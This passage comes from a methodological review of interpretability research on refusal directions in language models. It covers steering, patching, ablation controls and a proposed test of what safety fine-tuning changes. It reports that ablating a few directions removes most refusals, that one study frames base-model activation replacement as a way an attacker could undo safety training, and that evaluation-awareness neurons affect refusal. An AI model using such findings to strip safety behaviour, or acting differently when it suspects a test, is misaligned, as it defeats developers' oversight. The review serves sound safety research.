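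Steering alone shows only that moving a model's representation along a direction can change refusals. The experimenter chooses the value along that direction, so the result does not show which values real prompts produce. To show that the model normally uses the direction when deciding whether to refuse, researchers have to test ordinary prompts. Harmful and harmless requests must differ along the direction by enough to account for the decision, and changes within that range must change refusals. Showing what training changed requires comparing the model before and after it.

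A successful intervention also does not show that its direction is the only one that can control refusals. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, directions from three other standard methods (K-means, principal component analysis and singular value decomposition) controlled safety refusals too. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* accordingly presents its interventions as tests of whether a direction is relevant to refusal, not whether it mediates refusal.

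### Activations outside the normal range

Later layers learned to process the activations that real text produces, so their response to an unusual activation may reveal little about how they normally work.

Interventions can easily create unusual activations by accident. Suppose a cluster of activations is a disc of radius 1 centred at (0, 0), and two inputs have activations on its edge, at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Copying the second number of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the cluster. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that for almost any shape of cluster, enough copying of this kind will produce activations outside it. They also found that three common methods, including patching along a difference in means, produced activations measurably different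 from natural ones.

An intervention can change a hidden state h into one that ordinary inputs don't produce. Some of these changes are harmless. For example, if the next weight matrix W maps the change v to zero, then W(h + v) = Wh and the model behaves as before. Other changes make the model give the expected answer, but through a pathway that ordinary inputs never activate.

To find out how to detect this, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so Liu and Chen knew exactly which interventions relied on them. Checking that an altered activation lay close to natural ones did not help detect these interventions. On a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", successful interventions that relied on a planted pathway tended to produce activations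 closer to natural ones than other successful interventions did.

Liu and Chen's test examines later layers. It reruns the model while keeping each later neuron within the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much this weakens the decision. This is the best available answer to the concern about unusual activations. In the models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range. For patching along a difference in means, the method closest to refusal steering, the figure was at most 0.2%, even though they scaled the difference by up to five times.

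The reassurance is limited because the tasks involved grammar, pronouns and names, not refusal. In addition, the test detected at most 2.6% of planted cases in which each neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual, compared with 80–94% of the more visible cases.

Small interventions reduce the risk. When Li and colleagues replaced single neurons with their averages over safe requests, the patched activations kept, on average, more than 99.5% of their original length. The largest pushes in the experiments by Kazei and by Goel and colleagues are much riskier, and results from pushes that large are good evidence of control at most.

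### Patches that work through dormant pathways

A patch along one direction can also succeed by combining two directions that the model does not use together. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden numbers:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

Only the third number carries information from the input to the output. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second is always 0, although changing it could affect the output.

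An input of 1 gives h = (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives h = (5, 0, 5). Patching the third number from the second case into the first gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to length one, instead gives (3, 2, 1). The output is still 2·2 + 1 = 5, although the third number has not changed. This patch added part of the difference between the first numbers to the second number, which is normally 0.

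Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. The model had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a bag to", where the right next word is "Mary". They trained two directions, one in the hidden activations of an MLP layer and one in the residual stream, so that patching along either would make the model prefer the other name. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

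| What the patch copied | MLP layer (%) | Residual stream (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8 | 123.6 |
| One trained direction | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| The same direction, without the part that later weights ignore | 13.5 | 127.5 |

Copying the whole MLP activation did not help, but copying one direction within it had a large effect. Most of that effect vanished when the ignored part of the direction was removed, as the dormant-pathway account predicts. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect, and Makelov and colleagues consider patches there less prone to this problem. That is encouraging for refusal research, which takes most of its directions from the residual stream.

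In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They regard such effects as facts about how networks represent information, which interpretability methods should be able to discover. They also think the GPT-2 evidence is weak because the MLP patches changed the predicted name at most 4.2% of the time. Makelov and colleagues prefer the graded measure because several components often share a task, so a component can matter even if it doesn't change the answer by itself.

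Another objection is that the test rejects sound directions. In the toy network, Wu and colleagues take the third hidden number, which both sides agree is the real carrier of the signal, and remove the part that the output weights ignore. This leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that vector raises the output only from 1 to 1.8.

The figure is low because the vector is shorter than length one. Makelov and colleagues define a patch with a vector of length one, which makes the hidden numbers (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output 2·1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so the sound direction passes. The misleading direction also passes, because the network has a single output and removing the ignored part leaves the same vector in both cases. The toy network is too simple to show whether the test can separate sound directions from misleading ones.

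Both sides of the dispute agree that the patch changes the output, so the dispute does not affect claims that the patch can control the model's behavior. For claims about what the model uses when no one intervenes, comparing the patch with one that copies the whole activation is a sensible precaution.

### Backups that hide a necessary component

The problems described so far can make a direction look more important than it is, but backup components can make it look less important by hiding the effect of removing it.

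*Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) shows how much an intervention's apparent success can depend on the number of directions removed. Nakamura compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, ranked the directions along which activations had changed most on harmful prompts, and ablated the highest-ranked ones in the tuned model. In Gemma-2-9B, ablating one direction removed nearly all refusals. In Qwen2.5-7B, ablating three directions reduced the refusal rate from 96% to 54%, and ablating twenty reduced it to 1%.

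Llama-3.1-8B refused 97% of the prompts before ablation, 80% without the top three directions and 92% without the top five. Neither the fourth nor the fifth direction had a large effect alone, so the directions seem to interact. A researcher who ablated only the top five would have concluded that they hardly mattered, since ablating random directions gave a similar result. But refusals collapsed when Nakamura ablated twenty directions over a wider band of layers.

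A better test removes progressively larger sets of components and reports the result for each set. Li and colleagues' repeated search for backup neurons follows the same idea. Neither approach can prove that a component is unnecessary, because another backup may remain.

### Directions selected for their effect

If researchers search for the direction that changes refusals most, the size of the change they cite as evidence that the model uses that direction is partly a result of the search.

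*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) measures the effect of patching with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it produces a chosen answer. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B is given a movie review, and the measure is how strongly it favours "terrible" over "great" as the next word. Replacing the whole input shifts this preference by an amount T. Copying over only the entire last activation before the output also shifts it by exactly T, because the input can affect the output only through that activation. Copying one DAS direction within that activation shifts it by 3T.

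They prove that, when changes are small enough for a linear approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole:

effect of the direction + effect of the rest = T

If the total effect is T and the direction contributes 3T, the rest must contribute about −2T. The direction has such a large effect because it leaves out everything that normally offsets that effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, from rewarding a larger effect to matching T, the result was close to T across fourteen models, so most of the excess came from the objective.

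A search for a direction that changes a model's behaviour can also exploit hidden pathways. When Liu and Chen trained distributed alignment search (DAS) on models with their more visible planted pathways, 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task worked mostly through those pathways. In GPT-2, penalising unusual activity in later layers cut that share from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. Researchers can therefore find a direction that works through the model's own mechanism if they build such a constraint into the search.

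This problem affects some refusal studies more than others. It is greatest when researchers optimise a direction for its effect on refusals, as Wollschläger and colleagues did. It is smaller when they use that effect only to choose among candidate directions, as Arditi and colleagues did. COSMIC chooses a direction by internal similarity, which is less circular.

Copying the whole activation at the same place gives a useful upper reference for the effect of a single direction. If one direction has a larger effect, the excess needs an explanation. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, no single direction restored more refusals than the whole activation did. However, because refusal rates cannot exceed 100%, they can hide an excess that could show in the gap between refusal and compliance logits, which has no upper limit.

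### What control conditions can rule out

Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) give a good example of a controlled steering experiment in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*. They tested three models that accept images, using questions that the images could not answer. A refusal here means declining to answer for lack of evidence, so the results may not carry over to refusals of harmful requests, but the same controls apply.

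The researchers computed a direction by subtracting the mean activation on questions that a model had answered from the mean on questions that it had refused, matching the two groups by type of question. They chose the layer and strength on 250 validation questions and tested the direction on 900 others, with different images. They also tested two control directions at the same layer and strength. One was random, and the other came from repeating the subtraction after shuffling the labels "answered" and "refused" within each type of question.

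The table shows how many percentage points higher the refusal rate was with the real direction than in each comparison, when the prompt contained no extra instruction.

| Model | Compared with no steering | Compared with random direction | Compared with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 8.0 | 8.1 | 9.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | 4.4 | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.2 | 6.0 | 5.2 |

Pushing activations the same distance in a random direction did not raise refusals, so general disturbance does not explain the increase. A random direction is a fairly weak control, however, because real activations vary mostly along a limited set of directions, and a random one is nearly perpendicular to all of them. A direction computed from shuffled labels is a stronger control because it comes from real activations and preserves differences between types of question. Keeping the layer and strength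 the same rules out that the real direction did better only because of where or how strongly the researchers applied it.

A search over layers and strengths will find some setting that works by luck on the questions used for the search. Testing on separate questions rules out this error, because luck should not carry over to new questions. But a direction that works through a dormant pathway will do so on new questions too, so this test does not address that problem.

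Suresh and colleagues also checked whether steering made the models refuse indiscriminately. None of the models refused any of 704 requests to describe an image, with or without steering, and accuracy on a general test changed by less than half a percentage point. The researchers tested only one random and one shuffled direction per model, in two of their seven prompt conditions, so the results don't show how often a random direction would work as well.

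Even with these controls, they conclude only that the direction can causally influence refusals, and say the results do not show that the unmodified model represents or computes visual uncertainty through it. This is the right conclusion because every control compares one artificial intervention with another.

An activation usually has only a small component along a random direction, so ablating a random direction as a control changes the activation less than ablating the refusal direction does. A fair comparison removes an equal amount along both directions, as Wei and colleagues did in their experiments with images.

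### Isolating one pathway

A steering vector built for another purpose can also change refusals because it overlaps with the refusal direction. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering tended to raise attack success less when the vector pointed more closely along the refusal direction, with correlations from −0.78 to −0.96. Someone who steers a model toward another trait and sees more refusals therefore cannot conclude that the trait causes refusal.

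Reasoning models sometimes write that a prompt looks like a test. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) changed the neurons associated with such remarks in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, and both the remarks and refusals became less common. The model might refuse less because the remarks are missing from its written reasoning, because it is less aware of being tested, or because the same neurons also contribute directly to the refusal direction. The researchers designed a comparison that separates these possibilities.

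Feng and colleagues compared three conditions:

- **A:** the unmodified model.
- **B:** the model with the neurons changed.
- **C:** the model with the neurons changed in the same way, but with their original contribution along the refusal direction preserved.

Suppose B changes a layer's output by (−3, 2), where the first number is the component along the refusal direction, and C changes it by (0, 2). B and C differ only in that component, so the difference in refusals between them measures the effect of the neurons' contribution along the refusal direction. The difference between A and C measures the effect of the rest of the change.

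The contribution along the refusal direction accounted for about half of the fall in refusals. Feng and colleagues split the rest according to whether the original reasoning had contained a remark about being tested, and found that the loss of these remarks explained at most about a tenth of the total fall.

The design depends on having the right direction. If refusal also depends on directions that C does not preserve, their effect counts as part of "everything else". The remaining change of (0, 2) can also alter the refusal component in later layers. Feng and colleagues therefore measured only the neurons' direct contribution along one estimated direction per layer, not their whole effect on refusal. Within those limits, the comparison is much more informative than steering, because it starts with an effect and measures how much of it travels by a particular route.

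### A test for safety fine-tuning

The same logic can test whether safety fine-tuning works by separating the clusters. The test needs two versions of a model, one from just before safety tuning and one from just after, with no other training in between. Both read the same input. Let h₀ and h₁ be their activations at the same layer and token, and let d be a vector of length one along the line between the safe and unsafe means. The experimenter keeps the tuned weights but gives the input its old position along the line:

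h₁′ = h₁ + (d·h₀ − d·h₁)d

The swap replaces h₁'s component along d with h₀'s and leaves the rest of h₁ unchanged. If h₁ is (6, 4), h₀ is (2, 1) and d is (1, 0), the result is (2, 4). The reverse swap gives the untuned model's h₀ the component of h₁ along d, so (2, 1) becomes (6, 1).

Counting refusals of harmful requests in all four combinations of weights and position shows how much of training's effect the position carries. These numbers are invented:

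| Weights | Refusals with old position (%) | Refusals with new position (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety tuning | 5 | 20 |
| After safety tuning | 40 | 95 |

Training raises refusals from 5% to 95%, an increase of 90 points. With the tuned weights, moving unsafe inputs back to their old position removes 55 of those points (61%). With the untuned weights, moving them to the new position adds only 15 points (17%). This gap would mean that training both moved unsafe inputs and changed later layers to produce refusals for inputs in the new position, and that the two changes depend on each other.

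If restoring the old position left refusals at 95%, the clusters at that layer would be a by-product of training, or the model would have another way to produce refusals. If the new position alone raised the untuned model's refusals to 95%, its later layers would already have been able to produce refusals, and training would only have needed to move the inputs.

For the result to be informative, the swap has to happen before the last layers, because a patch in those layers can change the output almost regardless of mechanism. If later layers can rebuild the missing component, the experimenter should repeat the swap at each of them. The experimenter should also compute the direction from the means alone, using separate prompts, rather than search for the direction with the largest effect. The result may differ between the end of the instruction, where the clusters mostly reflect harm, and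 the end of the prompt, where they mostly reflect whether the model is about to refuse.

Swapping everything except the position would show how the rest of the activation affects refusals. Moving activations the same distance in other directions would show the effect of any change of that size. The test should also include harmless requests that sound dangerous, because a swap that makes the model refuse everything has not reproduced the effect of safety training. Running the four combinations on successful jailbreaks would show whether training failed to move the activations for those inputs or moved them without causing a refusal.

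### How close existing studies come

Nakamura's study provides much of what this test requires, including a formula for replacing part of a tuned model's activation with the corresponding part from the base model. It presents this replacement as one way an attacker could undo the effects of training. Its experiments delete that part instead, which can leave the activation in a state that neither model would produce. The base models also had no instruction tuning, so they differ from the tuned models in more than safety training.

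Researchers often give a tuned model its chat format and a base model plain text, which can distort the test because part of the difference between their activations then comes from the format. In the study, using the same format for both models reduced the estimated number of directions that training had changed by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9.

Training also shifts harmless inputs. Suppose it moves harmful inputs from 2 to 8 along the line and harmless ones from 1 to 4. Harmful inputs shift by 6, but harmless inputs shift by 3 as well, so the separation grows by only 3. When Nakamura subtracted the shift on harmless prompts, the cosine similarity between the main direction of the change and Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction rose from 0.18–0.39 to 0.50–0.86. A strict version of the mediation test would swap only the part of the shift specific to harmful inputs.

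Lee and colleagues came closest to the swap when they copied a single direction between two versions of a model. But like Guo and colleagues, they studied how later training removes refusals, not how safety training creates them. Chen and colleagues isolated a safety-training step but copied thousands of neurons instead of one direction.

*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines whether the direction extracted from a model after further training still mediates refusal. This test can show that each version has a working refusal direction, but not how much of the difference between versions that direction mediates.

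The obstacle is mostly a lack of suitable pairs of models. Developers usually combine safety data with other data, and many release only the final version. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by training both versions themselves, and it would be reasonable to run the swap on their models.
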